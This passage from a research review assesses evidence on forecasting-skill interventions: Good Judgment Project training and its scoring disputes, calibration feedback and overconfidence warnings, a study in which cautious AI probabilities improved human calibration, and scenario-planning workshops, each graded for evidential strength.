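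The extra weight on later days probably had little to do with this. The three scores that account for missing days agreed almost perfectly, although two weight all days equally and one gives later days more weight. The penalty for days without a forecast was therefore probably the crucial change, which suggests that the trained group left more days empty. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training takes time and so delays people's first forecasts. But the lesson took an hour or less and questions stayed open for 112 days on average, so this explanation is weak unless many people put off the lesson. Trained people may instead have waited until they had looked up a base rate, but the study didn't test either idea.

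This doesn't prove that training failed. The researchers checked 29 characteristics against each score and used a very strict test to avoid false positives, so they could easily have missed a small but real effect. Also, in year 1, among people who had forecast by the end of a question's first week, the trained ones were more accurate at that stage, and waiting can't fully explain that gap.

The case for the time-weighted score also rests on the assumption that better forecasters tend to start earlier. Schuler and colleagues built this link into simulated tournaments of 200 forecasters whose true ability they knew, and the time-weighted score tracked ability better than the usual score. When they removed the link, the advantage disappeared.

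An organisation may also not want a score that gives most weight to the final days, because it may already have made its decision by then. Schuler and colleagues reply that someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky the first time. Giving late days more weight is reasonable for measuring ability, but it doesn't help a ministry that has to decide in the first month. Penalising days without a forecast is easier to defend, because a missing forecast doesn't help an organisation. The lesson also had no clear benefit on the two scores that fill in those days and weight all days equally.

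### Forecasters who choose their questions

People in the tournament also chose which questions to answer, and someone who picks easy ones will look skilled. Exam designers have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. A right answer to a hard question then raises the estimate of a pupil's ability more than a right answer to an easy one.

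*Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* extended this approach from right and wrong answers to probabilities, and applied it to geopolitical forecasts. A simple version, which Schuler and colleagues used in their simulations, is

expected probability on the correct outcome = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the forecaster's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates able forecasters from weak ones. With a set to 1, someone of ability 1 would give the correct outcome about 73% on a question of difficulty 0, and only 27% on a question of difficulty 2. If news lowers the harder question's difficulty from 2 to 0 by its final week, the same person would then say 73%. The model puts the improvement down to the easier question, and the estimate of ability stays the same.

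Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, fitted models of this kind to the first two years of the tournament. They added factors for strategic behaviour, meaning which questions people chose and when they answered them. The best-fitting models included at least one such factor. In those models, the estimated effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank or disappeared, and in some cases became negative.

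This is the most direct challenge to the original claim, but it doesn't cast doubt on the random assignment. Any gap between the two groups, on any score, still comes from the lesson or from chance. The lesson can change several things at once, though. If it only taught people to skip questions they know nothing about, it would improve their average scores, but a manager who gives every analyst the same questions would see no improvement. Both conclusions could follow from the same sound experiment, because the tournament score combines people's judgment with their choice of questions and timing, and Hauenstein and colleagues were trying to isolate the judgment.

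People choose their questions after the lesson, so once an analysis removes the effects of choice and timing by comparing trained and untrained people who behaved alike, the comparison is no longer randomized. For example, an untrained person who answers on the first day may be unusually keen, while a trained person may do it only because the lesson encouraged it. Comparing them could make the lesson look harmful even if it had helped everyone who took it. The reversed effects are therefore weak evidence that training makes people worse. The shrinking effects are harder to dismiss, because trained people did cover fewer questions and return to each one more often. But the benefit had survived Mellers and colleagues' own correction for timing, so the result seems to depend on how the analysis makes the correction.

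In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replied that question choice and timing are "not bugs but features or skills that accurate forecasters must have". The same document proposes a joint experiment with Hauenstein and colleagues in which everyone would answer every question in the same period, and the researchers would vary who got the lesson and who worked in a team. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, lists it as a funded research proposal.

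Both sides are partly right about what a good forecaster does, but the proposed experiment would be a better guide for most workplaces than the tournament was. Government analysts, for example, mostly work on questions and deadlines that other people set. Knowing which questions to skip is still useful to people who can choose their own, such as investors.

### Better explanations, but no clear gain in accuracy

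In an appendix to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Tetlock and their co-authors examined how the lesson affected people's reasoning. They compared 214 trained and 199 untrained forecasters, all of whom joined the tournament in its second, third or fourth year. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, scored the forecasters' written explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or relying on gut feeling.

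Trained people wrote longer explanations, with an average of 42.5 words compared with 29.0 for untrained people. Any pattern is more likely to appear in a longer text, so the researchers adjusted for length. Five patterns were still clearly more common among trained people, including the use of statistics, the combination of statistics with causal reasoning, and reliance on facts. These patterns are close to what the lesson taught. Across the tournament, 19% of explanations used statistical reasoning and 77% used causal reasoning.

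The trained newcomers were hardly any more accurate, with a gap between the groups of 0.01 standard deviations over the three years combined. In the second year alone, the trained group had a lead of 0.34 standard deviations, about as large as some of the original gains, but that year had too few newcomers to rule out chance. In the third and fourth years, the differences were small.

Lack of data doesn't fully explain the combined result. With about 200 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly ±0.2 standard deviations. The gains in the project's own comparison were larger, about 0.6 standard deviations in year 2 and 0.3 in year 4. If the lesson had helped these newcomers that much, the analysis would probably have detected it.

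The two studies included different sets of people, however. The original comparison left out anyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer, while the newer one included only people who had written optional explanations. Both filters depend on what people did after they were randomly assigned, so random assignment doesn't fully protect either comparison from bias. In year 4, for example, the original analysis found that trained newcomers did better, while the later one found little difference.

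The appendix also bears on whether good reasoning habits cause accuracy. Across the tournament, a combined score based on the 60 patterns had a correlation of 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy. If the habits made people accurate, teaching them should have made forecasts better, but the lesson changed the habits without reliably improving accuracy. The changes may have been too small to matter. Another possibility is that skilled forecasters write this way because they are skilled, and others gain little by copying them. The researchers call for an experiment, designed in advance, that would measure training, reasoning and accuracy together.

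### The claim with the best support

The best-supported claim is that the lesson made people's probabilities less extreme and less noisy. Three analyses using quite different methods support this: Moore and colleagues' comparison of confidence with results, Karimi Motahhar and Gruca's study of first forecasts, and the BIN model. However, all three used data from the same tournament, so they aren't independent experiments. The questions were all about geopolitics or economics, and none of these analyses shows that the effect would carry over to technology.

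The evidence that the lesson gave people more insight is much weaker. Under the BIN model, the probability that the trained group had more information than the untrained group is 52% for people working alone and 97% for people in teams, though the estimated gain for teams is small. Mellers and colleagues' finding of better resolution doesn't settle whether the lesson increased insight, because less noise would also improve resolution.

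It is not yet known whether the lesson would improve accuracy if everyone had to answer the same questions at the same time. The lesson did improve results on the score that the project used, but people could raise that score through their choice of when to start and which questions to answer. If the lesson helps mostly by reducing noise, its benefit may also overlap with that of averaging forecasts, which works mostly by reducing noise too. An organisation that already averages ten people's forecasts might then gain less from the lesson than one that relies on a single analyst.

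## Calibration practice and short lessons on overconfidence

If the Good Judgment Project's one-hour lesson helped mostly by making probabilities less extreme, a shorter exercise aimed only at overconfidence might help about as much. Psychologists have tried such exercises since the 1950s, and several companies now sell them. Nearly all the experiments tested people on quiz questions or pictures, not on forecasts of events.

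### The practice loop

Calibration practice starts with a batch of questions that have known answers. For a true-or-false statement, such as that New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020, the person picks an answer and says how likely it is to be right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. For a quantity, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, the person gives a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. A trainer or a program then groups the answers by stated confidence and plots how often each group was right, which gives the person's calibration curve. Someone who said 90% twenty times and was right 14 times can see that they are right only about 70% of the time when they feel 90% sure. In the next batch, they say 70% when they feel that sure, then check their new curve.

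A calibration curve is reliable only when it is based on many answers. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers at 90% confidence will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time, and could easily mistake this bad luck for overconfidence.

A warning that most people are overconfident is much quicker, because the person doesn't have to answer any questions first. But it describes people in general, so a reader who is already well calibrated or too cautious will get worse by following it. For example, Friedman cites an analysis by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which were underconfident overall.

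### Feedback on one's own record

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested very intensive practice with feedback. Participants completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After every session they received their calibration curve and scores, and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement followed the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern, so most of the benefit of practice may come from reviewing one's own record once.

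Benson and Önkal (1992) had people forecast football games instead of answering quiz questions. People who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, mainly by becoming less confident. Those who received feedback on their resolution did not improve on any measure. This is unsurprising, because a poor resolution score doesn't help anyone work out which team will win.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback with teaching people about the subject. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. Then they randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group saw their own calibration curves and got a few minutes of individual advice, mostly about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another had a 30-minute lecture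 on art history, and the third did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides. The table gives the results for the harder half of the slides, before and after.

| Group | Overconfidence | Slides judged correctly | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own calibration curve | 19 points, then 11 | 56%, then 58% | 0.293, then 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 18 points, then 18 | 57%, then 71% | 0.287, then 0.233 |
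| Unrelated task | 19 points, then 17 | 58%, then 60% | 0.286, then 0.273 |

Only the feedback reduced overconfidence, and only the lecture improved knowledge. On the Brier score, where lower is better, only the lecture group improved significantly more than the students given the unrelated task. But on the easier slides, the lecture raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11, presumably because the students now felt they knew about art. The students who got feedback went from 4 points of overconfidence on those slides to 2 points of underconfidence.

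This is a grade B experiment. Students took the test straight after the training and could keep their curves and notes beside them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have remembered the advice a week later.

### Feedback without a trainer

Individual advice takes a trainer's time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In 2023, Stone and colleagues gave people computer-generated feedback on their own records in two experiments, one on predicting baseball games and one on a modified game of blackjack. The feedback made people less confident than a control group, but clearly improved their calibration only in the blackjack experiment.

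Many practice programs also award points for each answer. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, argues that a good points system for learners must do more than reward honest probabilities. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested a points system designed for practice, first with 610 people and then with another 871. Participants saw their points after each answer, along with summaries of their over- or underconfidence, but their calibration did not improve.

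These two experiments were far larger than Stone and Opel's, so the failure deserves a lot of weight. People may need someone to explain the curve and tell them what to change, as the experimenters did in the older studies. The older studies were also small, and small studies are more likely to be published when they find an effect.

Telling people the right answers has had mixed results. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, some interns with feedback and some without, and then another 10 with no feedback. Confidence matched accuracy better among those who had received feedback, but they had also become better at diagnosis, so they may not have become better at judging their own certainty. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, showing doctors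 the correct diagnosis did not improve their calibration and made them less confident about the cases they had diagnosed correctly.

### Better calibrated or just less confident

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant, has trained more than a thousand people in calibration, and his company sells an online course that takes three to four hours. The course has six rounds of questions with feedback and teaches a technique called the equivalent bet. Suppose someone says they are 90% sure that their range contains the population of Toronto. They can choose to win $1,000 if the range is right, or to spin a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. Anyone who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% sure, and should widen the range until the two bets look equally good.

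Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested this course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The researchers had no ties to the company and paid the normal price. About a week before the course, each analyst answered 20 true-or-false questions and gave 20 ranges, all about the populations of cities. They answered a similar set after the course, usually a day later.

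The analysts' ranges had been much too narrow, and improved a lot. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more so after it, even though they got slightly fewer answers right (76%, down from 80%). Averaged over both kinds of question, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1. The final figure is close to zero because the analysts were still overconfident in their ranges and underconfident in their true-or-false answers, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

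If the course had taught people to judge how sure to be, they should have become more confident where they had been too cautious. The analysts who improved most on the ranges were no more likely than the others to improve on the true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly lowered confidence in general. They note that its materials cover overconfidence much more than underconfidence, so a more balanced course might work better. The study is grade D because it had no control group, but that is unlikely to explain why the same people got better at one task and worse at the other.

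### A two-minute warning

Friedman could survey each official only once, which ruled out practice, so the study tested a warning about other people's overconfidence. The 1,894 participants came from more than 40 countries and were attending four military colleges, where usually more than 90% of a class took part. They were much closer to a normal workforce than the Good Judgment Project's enthusiastic volunteers. Each participant judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true.

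In the experiment, 689 randomly chosen officials first spent an average of two minutes reading a short note. It contained a calibration curve showing that earlier groups had been overconfident, and an explanation that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain every time. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions. Those who read the note had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, a difference far too large to be chance.

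Both groups did worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The note closed about two fifths of the gap between that score and the one officials got without the note. A typical answer was about 78% (or 22%) without the note and about 73% (or 27%) with it. Friedman estimates that this drop in certainty accounts for 91% of the improvement. Friedman advises officials to go much further than they did, and to treat something that seems likely as closer to 60% than 90%.

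A general warning about overconfidence would also not fully correct officials' tendency to believe whatever statement they read. For some questions, Friedman gave half of the officials a statement and the other half its opposite, such as that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, or the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. If a warning led officials to move averages of 65% and 45% halfway to 50%, the new averages of 57.5% and 47.5% would still add up to 105%. Friedman recommends that analysts spread their probabilities over several explanations instead of judging one at a time.

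The experiment gets a grade of B because about 96% of the judgments concerned current facts. Friedman also collected 2,546 forecasts, on which the officials were, if anything, more overconfident. This suggests that the same warning is relevant to forecasts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder. Nobody took a second survey, so it is unknown whether the gain lasted even a day.

### Learning from a cautious AI

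*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration (2026)*, posted in November, reports a third way to reduce overconfidence, which is to show people predictions from an AI model that sounds unsure. The researchers recruited 300 people online to judge how likely pictures of white blood cells were to show blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Participants judged 100 cells, seeing the right answer after each one, and then another 100, seeing the AI model's prediction after each one. Finally, they judged 180 with no help, and a better Brier score raised their chance of a $4 bonus.

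The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the same model's predictions in one of three forms. The model was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because it had learned from human probability judgments. Another group saw probabilities corrected to match the model's accuracy, which were above 90% or below 10% for more than four fifths of the cells. The third group saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

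Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, so the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. In the other two groups, the error started at a similar level and barely changed.

Participants classified only about 70% of the cells correctly at the start. A model that is right 94% of the time can justifiably report 97% confidence, but a person who is right 70% of the time and copies that confidence will be badly overconfident. The cautious probabilities happened to suit the novices much better. All three groups became about three percentage points more accurate, and the researchers found no sign that those shown the cautious probabilities had learned which cells were hard to classify. They had picked up a general level of certainty, much as Friedman's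 officials did from the note.

The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their main analyses beforehand, and it gets a grade B. It tested novices on one visual task in a single session of about an hour. An AI model this cautious would presumably harm learners who were already underconfident. The researchers say their result doesn't justify secretly misreporting a model's certainty, and that anyone using toned-down probabilities for teaching should say so.

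### From quiz facts to real events

Practice on factual questions helps a forecaster only if the improvement carries over to forecasts of events. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether their participants had also improved on other probability tasks, and found modest gains on several related tasks and none on two others.

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether training in one subject improves calibration in another. They asked 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students to give ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. Then 25 of the students received their own calibration curves and advice on how to improve. The share of their ranges that contained the answer rose from 42% to 59%, which was better than the control group but still well short of 80%.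 On petroleum engineering questions in the same format, 50% of the trained students' ranges contained the answer, about the same as in the control group.

Babadimas and colleagues suspect that the students didn't recognise that a lesson learned on trivia also applied to their own field. The evidence is weak, however. The researchers formed the groups by matching scores rather than at random, and moved two students who had failed a test on the feedback into the control group. In addition, 72% of the controls had already learned about calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group, which could have hidden a benefit. In *Takeaways from calibration training*, someone who practised on about 500 questions describes a similar difficulty when the type of question changed, but this is only one person's impression.

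Sport provides a somewhat better test because the outcomes lie in the future. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training with the more challenging version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The researchers call the study exploratory. They estimated the effect by comparing students with similar characteristics, a method that can't rule out differences they didn't measure.

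Sports fans get results every week, so even this is far from forecasting a war or a new technology. The best evidence that calibration training can affect forecasts of world events is still the Good Judgment Project's lesson, which included a short calibration quiz. Forecasts were less overconfident for a year after the lesson, but the quiz was only a small part of it, and nobody tested the quiz separately.

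Trainers tend to be much more confident about transfer. In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, Hubbard and Seiersen (2016) say that 80% of Hubbard's trainees are ideally calibrated by their fifth set of questions, and they answer the question of whether this ability extends to real life with "an unequivocal yes". Their main evidence is a 1997 test in which Hubbard trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, a technology research firm, and then asked them for probabilities on 20 industry events, such as whether Intel would release a certain processor by 1 June. The analysts were almost perfectly calibrated, while 16 chief information officers who were clients of the firm and had no training were very overconfident.

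*Does calibrated probability assessment training work*, a forum post on whether quiz practice affects forecasting, describes technology chiefs as making more accurate predictions, but in the 2016 account the chiefs were the untrained group. The comparison is grade D because participants were not randomly assigned to training. The analysts assessed the technology industry for a living and might have beaten their clients without training, and Hubbard and Seiersen do not report the analysts' forecasts from before the course. With only 20 questions, a few surprises could also have changed the result.

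An often-repeated account of training at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell has the same weakness, but it describes a more promising method. Geologists there had been giving a 40% chance of oil to sites that produced it less than 20% of the time. The company had them estimate the chances for old sites from its own files, then told them what the drilling had found. Afterwards, about three in ten of the sites they gave a 30% chance produced oil. The geologists practised the kind of judgment they had to make at work, so the training didn't have to carry over to a new subject.

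*Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide from the consultancy the Behavioural Insights Team, compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit and repetition. It gives weather forecasters and bridge players as examples of how well calibrated people can become. These examples also favour practice on one's own subject. Kelly and Mandel note that both groups repeatedly get prompt feedback on the same kind of judgment. An organisation could copy this by having its staff practise on its own past questions, though few organisations have many questions about rare or distant events with known outcomes.

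Little is known about how long the effect of a short lesson lasts. Stone and Opel tested their students within the same two-hour session, and most of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took their second test within five days. Friedman distinguishes lasting training from a reminder that works only while it is fresh. A reminder can still be valuable, but it is best placed on the form where analysts enter their probabilities, so that they see it every time.

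## Scenario workshops

Calibration practice reduces overconfidence by showing people how often they are wrong. Scenario workshops try to reduce it by having a group describe several futures in detail and ask how its plans would fare in each. Participants don't have to state probabilities, and many practitioners think they shouldn't. Without probabilities the method is hard to score, so most experiments have measured how confident people feel or how widely their estimates spread.

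### From one decision to four stories

The most common version is Intuitive Logics, which Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) divide into eight stages in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. Suppose a city bus company has to replace 200 diesel buses and wants a plan that will hold up for ten years. The group first chooses that decision as its issue. It then lists the driving forces that could affect the decision, such as battery prices, emission rules, the electricity grid, passenger numbers and drivers' wages. Next, it groups related forces into clusters, each of which is a small diagram of causes that lead to one outcome, such as the price of a bus battery in ten years.

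For each cluster, the group picks two opposite outcomes that are as extreme as is plausible. It ranks the clusters by how uncertain they are and how much they matter, and keeps the top two. For the bus company, these might be the price of batteries (cheap or expensive) and how long the grid operator takes to connect a depot (quick or slow). The two uncertainties form the axes of a two-by-two grid. In the last stages, the group fills in each of the four boxes with details and turns it into a story about how that future came about.

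The group then tests its plans against the stories. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) describes a series of workshops in which participants build the grid at the first meeting and the organisers write the stories afterwards. At the second meeting, participants comment on whether the stories are plausible. At the third, they rate the risk and return of each possible decision in all four futures. The bus company's results might look like this, with invented ten-year costs in millions of pounds.

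| Future | 200 electric buses now | 50 electric buses now, the rest in three years | 200 diesel buses now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap batteries, quick connections | 95 | 100 | 130 |
| Cheap batteries, slow connections | 150 | 120 | 115 |
| Expensive batteries, quick connections | 105 | 110 | 120 |
| Expensive batteries, slow connections | 155 | 125 | 115 |

Buying in two stages is never the cheapest plan, but it never costs over £10 million more than the cheapest. Each of the other plans costs at least £35 million more than the cheapest in one of the futures. Planners call a choice like the two-stage plan robust because it does reasonably well in every future.

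### Why a good story can mislead

Supporters say the method works because people underestimate how much the world can change. *Scenario Planning*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives three reasons why they do. People start from the present and adjust too little, they struggle to weigh unfamiliar possibilities, and they set ranges that are too narrow. Writing several stories should make unfamiliar possibilities easier to picture.

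The Good Judgment Project's volunteers, however, overestimated the chance of change. So did the political experts whose forecasts Tetlock collected for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), according to LeCompte's review of the book. People could overestimate change over a few months, when most things stay the same, and underestimate it over 30 years, when few do. But on short-range questions, a workshop that makes change easier to imagine could lead them to overestimate it even more.

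Detail is another problem. Adding a detail to a story can only make it less likely, because the detail has to come true as well. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has only a 33% chance. Yet details also make a story easier to picture, and people often judge the detailed version likelier than the bare one, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Schoemaker (1993) argued in *Multiple scenario development* that scenario planning can use this fallacy to offset overconfidence, because vivid stories lead people to take change seriously. But the two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

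Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. According to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should, but the average expert's total for Canada was 158% afterwards. Each scenario had become more believable, and the experts hadn't lowered the probabilities of the others to compensate.

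The error also makes individual forecasts worse. Suppose exactly one of four futures will happen and a forecaster knows nothing that separates them. Giving each a 25% chance produces an average Brier score of 0.19 across the four questions, whichever future comes true. Giving each a 40% chance, for a total of 160%, produces 0.21, which is worse. The experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened, and LeCompte says limited evidence suggests scenario exercises reduce accuracy.

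The effect was strongest in the people Tetlock otherwise found to be better forecasters, whom he called foxes. Foxes draw on many ideas, while hedgehogs explain most things with one. Foxes who specialised in the topic inflated their probabilities the most, while hedgehogs tended to dismiss stories that didn't fit their theory. When shown that their numbers were inconsistent, hedgehogs mostly went back to their original forecasts, but foxes tended to keep the relative sizes of the probabilities they had arrived at during the exercise.

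These results support the claim about added-up probabilities much better than the claim about accuracy. Probabilities that total 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada. The accuracy result depends on the outcomes of only two topics, and in 1995 Quebec voted against independence by only about one percentage point. If the vote had gone the other way, the experts who had raised their estimates of a break-up might have looked more accurate. The accuracy finding is also a before-and-after comparison, so it gets a grade of D.

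Dividing each probability by the sum easily corrects the total, so that 40% out of 158% becomes about 25%. But organisers who ask for probabilities should make clear what the numbers refer to. If "cheap" and "quick" are defined precisely, the four boxes of the grid cover every possibility, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The four detailed stories leave out many other ways of ending up in the same boxes, so their probabilities should add up to less.

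### Experiments on confidence

Two early experiments found opposite effects of scenarios on people's confidence. Schoemaker asked MBA students to estimate quantities related to business issues they had chosen, such as a profit margin or a market share, and to give ranges they were 90% sure contained the true value. The students gave wider ranges after working through scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had 186 undergraduates read one scenario, two or none, then forecast subjects such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

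Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that Kuhn and Sniezek's results may differ from Schoemaker's because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew their subjects better. The two studies may also have measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek recorded people's confidence separately from the uncertainty in their estimates, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected the uncertainty. Someone can feel surer of a forecast because it has a story behind it and still give a wider range. Neither study shows whether people became more accurate, and a wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow.

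Results from other experiments in which people read ready-made scenarios mostly match Kuhn and Sniezek's. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios along with past sales figures. The scenarios made them more confident but no more accurate. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people who saw a second, opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts based on the first and were more confident in them. The second scenario seems to have made the first look more distinct, when it should have reminded people that either outcome was possible.

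Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, randomly assigned 68 business students to forecast sales of six products from charts alone or from charts with a best-case and a worst-case scenario. The researchers had generated the charts with random variation around expected sales of 125 units, so 125 was the correct forecast for every product. Students missed it by 17 units on average without scenarios and by 23 or 24 with them. Both groups were about equally overconfident.

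The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the most recent sales figure. On the steadier charts, students raised their forecasts by about 11 units without scenarios, and about 15 with them, for every 10 units that the last week's sales were above the product's average, although the forecasts should not have changed at all. The students who had read scenarios still rated them useful for forecasting, with average scores above 4 out of 5.

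This grade B result concerns two short paragraphs and next week's sales, so it may not apply to a workshop on the next ten years. Workshop participants also help write the scenarios they discuss. Goodwin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who wrote their own scenarios found them more plausible and became less overconfident, so the harm may come mainly from reading someone else's. But the students' ratings are a reason for caution about any study that relies on participants' own opinions of the exercise.

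One such study is Meissner and Wulf (2013), as summarised by Phadnis and colleagues. In an experiment with students, using scenarios reduced framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same option is worded differently, for example when an operation is described as having a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Choices shouldn't depend on wording, so reducing this bias is a real benefit, although it isn't a measure of forecasting accuracy. Using scenarios also made students rate their own decisions more highly, but this is much weaker evidence. The study gets a grade of C.

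### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied people more like those who attend real workshops. They ran three one-day workshops for US transport agencies planning freight investments, such as roads, rail lines and ports, for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners, and the agencies told them their views would inform real plans.

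A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. Within each type of organisation, the researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. At the workshop, a group of 10 to 15 experts discussed each scenario. Its members spread 100 points each across the investments according to how useful they would be in that future, and vetoed up to three as wasteful. The experts answered the original questions again after this morning session. In the afternoon, they heard the results for all the scenarios, and at the end of the day they answered the questions once more.

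In the second study, at an ocean port, the workshop had no overall effect on confidence. The experts were 81.1% sure on average before it and 81.4% sure after it, but they revised about 70% of their individual judgments. The changes after the morning session tended to follow the scenario. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgments became more favourable, compared with 47% for all investments. When it had found an investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain of a judgment beforehand were about half as likely to change it.

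Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, the differences between groups probably come from the scenarios. However, each expert's own votes helped decide whether the group counted an investment as useful, so some agreement between the expert's votes and the group's judgment was inevitable. Experts who were given a scenario in which ports do well became keener on ports, although that scenario was no more likely than the others. Groups that develop only one scenario, or run out of time for the rest, may come away with this bias uncorrected.

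In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency considered how to invest rather than whether to. The share of cases in which they chose the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while the share for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. This is the most direct evidence that a workshop can change the kind of plan people prefer, and it fits what the method's supporters claim. But none of the three studies had a control group, and a day of discussing the same investments without scenarios might have had a similar effect, so the changes in confidence and flexibility get a grade of D. The researchers could not tell whether the new judgments were better, because the results of the investments would not be known for decades.

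### Asking for surprises

Standard workshop instructions ask for outcomes that are extreme but still plausible. Derbyshire and colleagues suspected that people hear "plausible" as "probable", and so stay close to what they have already seen. They recruited 264 graduates online and gave each one diagrams of the driving forces behind UK house prices and Covid deaths in England, along with the figures for August 2021. Each person then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. The researchers asked one group for "probable" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "surprising" values.

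For house prices, the gap between the high and low values averaged about £76,000 in the "probable" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £193,000 in the "surprising" group. The "surprising" values were also the most spread out for Covid deaths, though the difference was smaller and a few enormous estimates had a large influence. The difference between the "plausible" and "probable" groups was small for house prices and could be due to chance for deaths. The complexity of the diagrams made no difference.

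Changing one word takes no extra effort, and groups that want to consider extreme outcomes have good reason to try it. The experiment gets a grade of C because it measured how extreme the answers were, not how accurate. More extreme values are useful for finding weak points in a plan, but as forecasts they could easily be less accurate, and they can't be treated as the ends of a 90% range. The participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes and were not experts on either subject.

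### Company success stories

The best-known argument for scenarios is the example of Royal Dutch/Shell, which began using them in the late 1960s. According to Phadnis and colleagues, other companies took notice when Shell responded successfully to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest US companies said they used scenarios. In a 2004 book chapter, Schoemaker, who wrote the three most cited articles on the subject, still called the evidence that scenarios are useful "anecdotal".

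The Shell story can't show what the company would have done in 1973 without its scenarios. A company that regularly writes several scenarios will eventually write one that resembles what happens, and people are more likely to retell that one. Shell also uses scenarios continually, so even a real benefit there might not carry over to a company that holds a single workshop.

Results from less famous cases are mixed. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review by the US foreign policy group fp21, reports that the US Coast Guard credits a 1998 scenario exercise with helping it adapt after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But twenty years after a 1997 exercise on New Zealand's health system, participants told researchers that people had discussed the scenarios briefly and then forgotten them. Researchers who studied exercises by Dutch local governments had trouble finding any link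 to later policy.

Phelps and colleagues (2001) found that firms using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may be more likely to do scenario planning. Another study, which fp21 describes, rated the foresight practices of 70 firms in 2008 and looked at their profits in 2015. Firms whose practices matched their needs had an average profitability of 16%, against 10% for firms that did slightly too little or slightly too much. Measuring foresight first makes it less likely that the 2015 profits caused it, but well-run firms may still be better at both foresight and making a profit. The result also depends on the researchers' judgment of how much foresight each firm needed.

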